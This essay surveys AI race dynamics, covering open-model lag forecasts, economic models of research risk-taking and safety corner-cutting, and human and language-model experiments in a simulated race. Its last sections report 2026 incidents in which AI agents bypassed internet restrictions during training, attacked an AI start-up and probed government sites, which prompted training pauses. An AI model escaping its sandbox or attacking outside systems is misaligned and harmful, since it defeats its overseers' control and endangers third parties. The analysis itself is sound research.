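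*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes open-weight models. Its scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of useful data, and by 2027 the frontier has moved to small, cheap models that people run on their own machines. Open developers would do best in this sort of world, but progress hadn't stalled by December 2026.

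### When second place is dangerous too

In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal describes a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal extrapolated from the machine learning of the time, when large organisations made most of the advances and smaller teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources.

Bergal's scenario is most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. It is also more likely if progress depends mainly on software, so that a lack of compute doesn't keep people out, or if individuals get much more compute and unsafe AGI turns out to be a fairly simple extension of existing methods. Organisations also have to be bad at keeping software secret, either because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it. Bergal adds a variant in which somebody builds safe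 AGI first, but it can't protect people from unsafe AGI built later.

The assumption about secrecy has held up fairly well. OpenAI hid its method for training reasoning models, and DeepSeek had its own version within months. The assumption about software looks weaker, since the frontier labs' compute explains much of their lead. It is still unclear whether safe AGI is much harder to build.

Even if compute keeps most people out, it won't do so forever. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between threefold and tenfold a year. Suppose the first unsafe AGI costs $1 billion to train. At the tenfold rate, someone with $10,000 could train an equivalent after five years, and at the threefold rate after ten and a half. Cheaper chips would bring both dates forward. Open weights could remove most of the wait, because running a finished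 model costs far less than training one.

### Playing the race as a game

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among several technologies, without knowing what the others chose. The most advanced technology is an AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

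In the games, more than one team often reached advanced AI on the final turn. Each of these teams then rolled dice to determine whether its AI was safe, and a single unsafe AI led to a bad ending. Leads were hard to protect because theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events across all the games. When both governments played only a small part, American companies tended to get ahead of Chinese ones, and China sometimes responded violently. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other.

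No team specifically plays an open developer. In early trials, the designers added teams that could neither do advanced research nor regulate it, and these teams rarely changed the outcome. An open developer with a model three months behind the leader's would be a much stronger player than those teams.

The game's rules may have contributed a lot to the ties. Every team works through the same sequence of technologies, and the facilitator can announce a breakthrough that all teams may then use. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in their record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were already interested in AI, and many worked in the field or were training to join it.

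A role-play like this can show which moves informed people find tempting under pressure. For example, players signed treaties to stop advancing AI and then continued in secret, which is useful to know when drafting a real treaty. The number of games that ended in a tie is very weak evidence of how likely a tie is in real life.

### The gap that was due to close on December 3

Nobody can yet check a forecast of who will build AGI first, but the date predicted in one forecast about open models has already passed. About six months before that date, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to open models' lag behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on about December 3, 2026.

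On the day itself, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index. Dborin used a different index, so the 93 days don't directly measure the error. But the gap hadn't closed on the Intelligence Index either, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models in early December.

Dborin had already given a good reason not to trust the line. Across 18 benchmarks from the same testing firm, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but the lag had grown moderately on most of the other tests.

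A line like this is also very sensitive to its endpoint. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, the lag was 9.8 months in December 2024 and 2.2 months when DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. If the second point is instead GLM-5.2, which came out in June and was 3.4 months behind, the line reaches zero about seven months later, around April 2027.

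If the gap kept shrinking in a straight line past zero, open models would also be ahead of closed ones by early 2027, which they can't achieve by copying alone.

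## When does it pay a developer to gamble on risky research?

A developer gains from risky research if it is behind, first place is worth much more than second, and it can survive a failure. A developer in the lead usually does better with more predictable research. Open-source developers seem to gamble less than this reasoning suggests, probably because following the leaders closely is already a decent business.

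The gambles here are technical: if the bet goes wrong, the project fails and the developer has wasted time and money. (Developers can also gamble with safety, in which case other people may pay for their bad luck.)

### Why a follower wants a wide spread

Suppose two developers each have one more model to train before the race ends, and the leader's model will score d points higher on average. Luck affects both scores, which follow bell curves (normal distributions) with standard deviation s_L for the leader and s_F for the follower. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average.

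If the two results are independent, the leader's margin also follows a bell curve, with average d and standard deviation √(s_L² + s_F²). The follower wins if the margin turns out negative:

P(follower wins) = Φ(−d / √(s_L² + s_F²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The follower may not be able to shrink d, but it can increase s_F by choosing a riskier project.

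The table shows the follower's chance of winning when d is 2, with a spread of 1 for a safe project and 3 for a risky one.

| Follower's project | Leader plays safe | Leader gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8% | 26% |
| Risky, same average | 26% | 32% |
| Risky, 0.5 points worse on average | 21% | 28% |

If the leader plays safe, gambling more than triples the follower's chance of winning. The gamble would still be worthwhile if it set the follower back half a point on average, and would become worse than playing safe only if the average loss reached almost 2.5 points, which is more than the original gap. The leader should play safe whatever the follower does.

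If the two developers are level, each wins half the time, however much their results vary. A risky project that is worse on average then only lowers a developer's chance of winning.

Economists have found the same pattern in races with many steps. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) shows that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead.

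Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, also lets the follower quit. Each competitor's progress k changes over time according to

dk = (1 + aπ)dt + aσ dw

A developer can take a safe path (a = 0), where progress is steady, or a risky path (a = 1), which changes its average speed by π and adds random movement (dw) of size σ. Only the leader can win, and the win comes at a random moment. If both developers play safe, the gap between them never closes, so the follower takes the risky path however much it lowers its average speed. The follower gives up once the gap gets too wide, and it gives up at a smaller gap when π is lower.

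In Liu's model, the leader also gambles if the risky path is better enough on average to be a good investment anyway. If the risky path is only slightly better, the leader takes it when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky result would end the contest.

### Ten followers

Now suppose the leader's score is fixed at 2 points above the followers' average. A single follower with a spread of 1 passes it 2.3% of the time. If ten followers try independently, the chance that at least one passes is

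1 − (1 − 0.0228)¹⁰ ≈ 21%

With a spread of 2, each follower has a 16% chance of overtaking the leader, but the chance that at least one of them does is 82%.

Against ten followers who each gamble with a spread of 2, the leader does better by gambling too. The best of the ten scores about 3.1 points above their average, which puts the leader effectively behind. The leader finishes first 18% of the time if it stands still, and 32% of the time if it takes a gamble with a spread of 2 that leaves its average score unchanged. The rule that leaders should play safe therefore depends on having few rivals, or rivals that don't gamble much.

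The figures of 21% and 82% assume that the followers' luck is independent, which isn't realistic for AI developers. Many open developers use similar designs, build on the same downloadable models and read the same papers. If a shared method works badly at large scale, it fails for everyone who uses it. Suppose half of the variance in each follower's result comes from a shared source, so that any two followers' results have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that at least one follower passes then falls from 21% to about 13% at a spread of 1, and from 82% to about 54% at a spread of 2.

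### Copying the leader or doing something different

A follower that uses the leader's methods tends to do well or badly when the leader does. If their results have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the margin is √(s_L² + s_F² − 2ρ s_L s_F). If both spreads are 1 and ρ is 0.5, a follower 2 points behind wins only 2% of the time, compared with 8% when the results are uncorrelated. Copying may well be the cheapest way to shrink the gap d, but it makes an upset less likely at any given d.

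Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, studied this choice with two firms and two research paths. If both firms take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them can't change. The laggard therefore wants to take a different path, while the leader wants to copy the laggard, as the leading yacht in a two-boat race copies its opponent's moves.

For example, suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the worse one, the laggard gains a step 22.5% of the time and loses one 27.5% of the time. It can catch up, but on average it falls further behind. If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it. The result also holds only with two firms, because a leader can't match ten rivals that are all trying different things.

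*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* extends the argument to contests with more competitors. If fewer than half of them win, each does better with results that vary more and are less like the others', and the opposite is true if more than half win. So if the AI market has room for most of its present developers, it makes sense for them to build similar models.

### Does competition produce too much risk?

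A gamble that is good for a developer may be bad for everyone else. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, start by observing that society benefits mostly from the best result, whoever produces it, whereas each firm cares a great deal about who does.

In their example, firm 2's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. If the winner's prize equals the quality of its result, the wider range raises firm 1's expected prize from 2.33 to 2.61 and lowers firm 2's from 2.33 to 2.28. The better of the two results rises from 4.67 to 4.89 on average. The gamble is worth 0.28 to firm 1 but only 0.22 to society, so if it costs an extra 0.25, firm 1 will take it even though society would be better off without it.

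Some gambling still benefits society in this example because it improves the best result. Dasgupta and Maskin claim that competing firms gamble too much, provided that very good results aren't too rare. They also conclude that firms choose projects that are too similar. A firm that tries something unusual makes it more likely that one firm succeeds when the other fails, but it doesn't profit when the rival is the one that succeeds.

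Other economists disagree about both claims. Cabral's *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (1994) finds that competing firms take too little risk. They crowd into safe projects that a rival would probably have completed anyway, so much of the private gain adds nothing for society. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986) finds that the answer depends on how lopsided the distribution of discovery dates is and on how much people dislike risk. In their model, neither firms nor society prefer similar or different projects for their own sake. According to Letina's *The road not taken* (2016), more intense competition makes research more varied.

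These models differ mainly in their assumptions about costs and prizes. Nobody has measured either well enough in AI development to know which model applies, so we can't use them to judge whether AI developers as a group gamble too much.

Theory is clearer about unequal prizes. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) models competitors who can each choose any distribution of results, at a cost. It finds that, for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make results better on average but also riskier. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) finds that players gamble for longest when the winner takes everything. If developers believe that the first to build advanced AI will dominate the world economy, they should gamble more than if they expect several companies to share the market.

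### When the gamble stops paying

The simplest exception is a developer whose income depends on its model's quality rather than its rank. The gamble that raises the follower's chance of winning from 8% to 21% also lowers its model's quality by half a point on average. If customers pay for quality alone, that half point is a pure loss. If first place also carries a bonus, the gamble is worthwhile only if the bonus is worth more than about 3.7 points of quality.

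A gamble also looks worse if losing it would bankrupt the company. Suppose the follower goes bankrupt if this gamble doesn't put it in the lead, but survives in second place if it plays safe and loses. Playing safe is then better if second place is worth more than about 15% of first place. An investor with shares in ten such companies might still want all of them to gamble, since one success could cover the losses from nine failures. Founders and employees can't spread their risk that way.

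The number of rounds left also matters. If the follower takes the same gamble every round, its average loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the spread of outcomes grows only with the square root of that number. The table shows the follower's chance of being ahead at the end if it starts 2 points behind and the leader always plays safe.

| Rounds | Follower always plays safe | Follower always gambles |
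|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% |
| 10 | 33% | 24% |

From the fifth round on, playing safe is better. A sensible follower would probably play safe early and gamble near the end if it was still behind. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* adds that a moderate spread is sometimes better than either extreme.

Waiting helps the follower only if it has some chance of catching up by safe methods, which it doesn't have in Liu's model. The advantage of waiting also depends on how soon the race will end, which nobody knows in the case of AI. A developer that expects its rival to automate AI research within a year might treat the next AI model as the last round, while one that expects decades of competition has little reason to hurry.

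### Uncertainty and the choice to pause

Uncertainty about who will win can also affect whether anyone races at all. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability and σ is the amount of uncertainty. The slightest lead decides the race when σ is very small, but the race is close to a coin toss when σ is very large. A state that races while its rival has paused gains an extra 0.15 of lead, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

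In a race between two equal states where the winner gets everything, pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% when σ is 0.1, but only to 32% when σ is 0.2. Pausing is less of a sacrifice at the higher σ because luck matters more and speed matters less. The formulas imply that a state would pause alone at σ = 0.1 only if it thought a catastrophe was at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. At σ = 0.2, the threshold falls to 2.2 times.

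More uncertainty has the opposite effect on a frontrunner with a big lead (Δ above roughly 0.26). If σ is small, such a state can pause and still expect to win. A larger σ makes its lead less secure, so it must fear catastrophe slightly more before it will pause on its own.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how often the weaker one wins by luck. Unlike the states, which cannot choose σ, a developer can choose how much the results of its own research vary.

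### What developers have bet on

Nobody has published a systematic count of the risky projects that AI developers have tried. The evidence consists of interviews and a few company accounts. It probably omits many failures, because companies have little reason to announce them.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, left the company to do risky research. In January 2026 he complained that the major labs were all refining the same transformer technology, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He said labs have to look strong constantly to keep their users and justify what they spend on chips, and that researchers on very high salaries don't want to risk their jobs. This fits the prediction that leaders play safe, and Dasgupta and Maskin's claim that rivals' projects are too similar. But this is one person's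 opinion, and he had just left to do the kind of work he said the labs were neglecting.

OpenAI's work on reasoning models is a counterexample, since a leading lab took the risk and succeeded. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company worked on reasoning for years, and that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had it within a few months. Liu's model allows leaders to gamble when the expected return is high enough. But outsiders don't know what return OpenAI expected, so almost any gamble by a leader could be made to fit the model.

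Quick copying makes gambling less attractive for everyone. A lab pays for its own failures but soon has to share its successes.

The Chinese open-source developer MiniMax took a technical gamble. Standard transformers use full attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the computation. MiniMax built models that replaced some of the full attention with lightning attention, which needs less computation. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the company recalls that this mixture had looked just as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, including in its own small-scale tests.

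MiniMax nevertheless went back to full attention for its M2 model in 2025, partly because standard software for running models had weaker support for methods that need less compute. Another such method, which uses only nearby tokens, also did worse on long texts. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that it scored 72 on one long-text test, against 90 for full attention. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use a new attention method designed to need less compute. The company could afford to try again because the first attempt hadn't ruined it. It seems to have been aiming for lower costs rather than an immediate lead, so this only weakly supports the theory.

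Other open developers have mostly improved on designs that already worked, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. This makes sense if a developer three months behind still attracts plenty of customers and many rounds of competition remain. But because the followers build on proven designs, their results are far from independent, so an upset is less likely than one would expect from the number of followers.

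The boldest bets come from new companies such as Safe Superintelligence. New labs often have no product or customers to support, so they can put most of their compute into research, although they may struggle to get enough chips (Fortune, 2026). According to the theory, a gamble is most attractive to developers like these, which have little income to lose and no second place to defend. But many of their founders left large labs because they believed in a different approach, so they might have made the same bet even if they had been ahead.

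People may also avoid risk when taking it would be to their advantage. Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020), in *The Risk of Caution*, asked 191 master's students in business and finance to choose between hypothetical research projects. Only the best-scoring quarter won prizes, of up to $100, so a wider spread of ratings could help them and couldn't hurt. Yet when two projects had the same average rating, participants chose the one with less spread 75% of the time. Showing them the variance explicitly made them more cautious.

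The participants were also most cautious when they had the smallest budgets. If research managers behave the same way, followers with little compute will gamble less than they should according to the theory. But the participants were students playing for small sums, and those who liked risk more chose riskier projects and did better. People who start AI companies probably like risk more than most people do.

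## Does falling behind make developers accept more danger?

Falling behind may make a developer more willing to cut corners on safety, but the evidence is weak. In formal models, the danger depends more on how close the race is and what each developer expects its rivals to do than on who is behind. In an experiment that simulated a simple race, players reacted more clearly to a rival's last move than to being behind.

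A developer that gambles with safety and loses could wipe out itself and possibly everyone else. That should make developers cautious, but a developer keeps most of the gain from winning and bears only part of the damage from a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this problem the hazard externality. A developer may also think that losing the race would be nearly as bad as the disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of falling behind a rival could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

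### Trading safety for speed

Many models of this problem build on the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, each of n teams has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so each extra unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

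A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It holds back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the highest safety the leader can afford is

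s = Δ / e

or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead were 0.4, the chance would be only 20%. The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader gives up some safety to keep it from winning. The race therefore becomes safer as the follower falls further behind.

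The average danger also depends on what teams know. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and a larger µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level s. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

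The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk in these examples. (When ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that has no need to cut corners.)

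Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can raise the risk because teams without it set their level of safety for a race of average closeness. If they learn that they are almost level, they cut safety sharply. They take more care if they learn that they are far apart, so public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public.

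The warning about public knowledge also depends on the assumption that the side with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race that the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. They found that publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each side know only its own, unless even a small lead makes victory nearly certain.

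Sharing the prize would reduce the enmity between firms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will donate a fraction of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms regard a rival's ordinary profits as 50% as bad as a disaster but its donations as only 20% as bad. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and, with a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. Firms have most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, but the winner might become powerful enough to break it.

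In all these models, teams choose their safety once. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two states instead learn more about a risky technology over time and decide when to deploy it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. The most dangerous follower in this model is one that can still win, hates to lose and can't win by careful methods.

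### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Firms can also slow down in the middle of a race and see whether their rivals do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms that care only about their own profits would do this.

Each firm can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change that speed at any time. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster occurs, may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold, but it doesn't depend on the follower's capability.

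Each firm's profit rises at rate α as its own capability grows and falls at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they slow down so that safety research can keep up. Under pacing, both firms advance at speed g once they are level at the threshold.

Starting from the threshold, racing adds 1 − g to each firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit growth rate rises by (1 − g)(α − β). Both would rather race and accept the danger if the hazard is lower than this increase, but both are better off pacing if it is higher.

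But if a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm's only gain from slowing down is less danger, and it gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth. It therefore keeps racing unless the hazard is above (1 − g)α. The table gives the resulting ranges, with α = 2 and β = 1 in the numerical columns. If the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

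| Hazard | If g = 0.5 | If g = 0.9 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | below 0.1 | racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | above 1 | above 0.2 | pacing only |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms have to give up less speed. In the middle range, the firms need to trust each other, because each will pace if it expects the other to and race otherwise.

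Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard of 0.9 and g = 0.5. The leader has a capability of 0.2, which puts it at the threshold, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then keep to that speed, they are permanently safe. If the follower keeps racing instead, the leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. Its expected profit is then 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

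In this model, falling behind makes a firm go faster, but the extra speed adds no danger because only the leader's capability affects the hazard. Even in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races at full speed until it catches up. This raises the follower's profit and shortens the leader's wait. If the follower went slower, the leader would have less reason to slow down for it.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the follower's AI is harmless as long as a more capable one exists. This assumption is poor if the follower is much less careful than the leader, or if criminals can use the follower's model more easily.

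If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because AI that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause. The firms in the model also tolerate a great deal of danger. Both firms in the example would rather race at any hazard below 0.5, which means a 39% chance of disaster in the first year if one unit of time is a year. These numbers are illustrative, and firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace.

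### Hidden capabilities

Pacing is harder to maintain if a firm can race in secret, using models it hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms will be moving at full speed.

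In the middle range, pacing is therefore possible only if the lag is short enough. A higher hazard allows a longer lag, so a firm that fears disaster more can tolerate more secrecy from its rival. With the same α, β and g and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. If a unit is a year, these lags are roughly one month and seven months.

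Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. More information often increased the danger in *Racing to the precipice*, but teams in that older model make one choice and can't respond to what they learn about each other. When firms can respond, being watched gives each of them a reason to act safely.

How much a firm trusts its rival also matters. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, starts from this exchange. In the model, a firm that stops can never restart, and stopping removes all further risk.

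If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. If the news travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes. They always do so if each thinks its rival is probably reckless and will never stop. With a moderate level of trust, speeding up the news can do harm at first, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

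*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* treats hidden models as harmless until their developer deploys them. But in 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run, which suggests that models can be dangerous before deployment.

### People in a simulated race

The 2026 experiments grew out of evolutionary race models, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. In Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes a fixed number of steps. Safe players receive a lower payoff in each round because of their precautions, while unsafe players skip the precautions and move faster. The more often a player has been unsafe, the more likely it is to suffer a setback, which hurts only that player. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which a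 player's products earn nothing if others find out that it has ignored safety.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game online. Each player acted as a company and chose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE moved the player forward 1 step, and UNSAFE 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose SAFE and 2 if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the player who chose UNSAFE earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

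After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

The table shows a player's expected earnings in a race of average length, nine rounds.

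| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival that is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, players do much better if they both always play safe than if they both always play unsafe. But a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe, so players are strongly tempted to make one at every level of risk.

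Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, 340 of whom finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. From the second round on, players chose UNSAFE 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but the players did not. The amount of risk players had chosen to take in a separate set of gambles before the race didn't matter either.

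At its standard settings, an evolutionary version of the game matches people's behaviour poorly. It predicts that 99% of moves will be unsafe at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. The fit improves when the model includes a lot of random behaviour.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing UNSAFE were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. But this link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

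The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Unsafe moves also put a player ahead, so the effect of position is hard to isolate.

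The rules also give followers a special reason to be reckless, since only winners can suffer a setback. A player who is well behind has little to fear from another unsafe move unless it ends up winning. In a race where a catastrophe would harm everyone, a developer that is behind would be harmed even if it lost.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the game to seven language models in August (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The table shows how often each chose UNSAFE in the first five rounds.

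| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most models also played much more uniformly than people. The researchers sorted whole sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and human players used all of them. All the Claude Opus 5 games fell into two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing SAFE. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half its games didn't fit any common pattern.

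Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The table of earnings shows that this is close to the best policy for two players who behave alike. People, by contrast, barely changed their behaviour between 60% and 90% risk.

The models also responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described it as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose UNSAFE 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose UNSAFE about 85% of the time in any position unless its instructions gave it a particular attitude to risk.

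Changing those instructions from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. If a company lets AI agents make safety decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could therefore matter more than the company's position in the race.

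It isn't clear that the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that wasn't one of them. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are a good reason not to use language models in place of people in simulated races.

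### From games to companies

The experiments give some evidence of how people respond to rivals, but companies might take more or less risk than the players did. The players were strangers competing for £2 who couldn't talk to each other. Companies can negotiate, and they have lawyers, customers and worried employees who might restrain them. They also have far more money at stake and investors who expect them to win, which might push them to take more risk.

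The players also knew exactly how dangerous an unsafe move was, whereas developers disagree about how dangerous their AI is. A developer that is behind can easily persuade itself that its own methods are safe enough. It may even believe that the leader is reckless and that overtaking it would make the world safer. In the terms of *Racing to the precipice*, such a developer has high enmity, and it would take large risks in the belief that they were justified.

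Evolutionary models are also poorly suited to catastrophes. Their players learn by copying those who did well, which makes sense for setbacks that happen often and hurt one company at a time, but not for a disaster that happens once and leaves no survivors to copy.

Some safety research pays for itself, because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. The trade-off between safety and speed in these games therefore applies mainly to precautions that customers don't notice, such as long tests before release or limits on what an AI can do inside the lab.

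OpenAI held back twice in 2026 by pausing work on its models. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the first pause on August 18, which followed an attack by the company's agents on the AI start-up Hugging Face. In late September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026).

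OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

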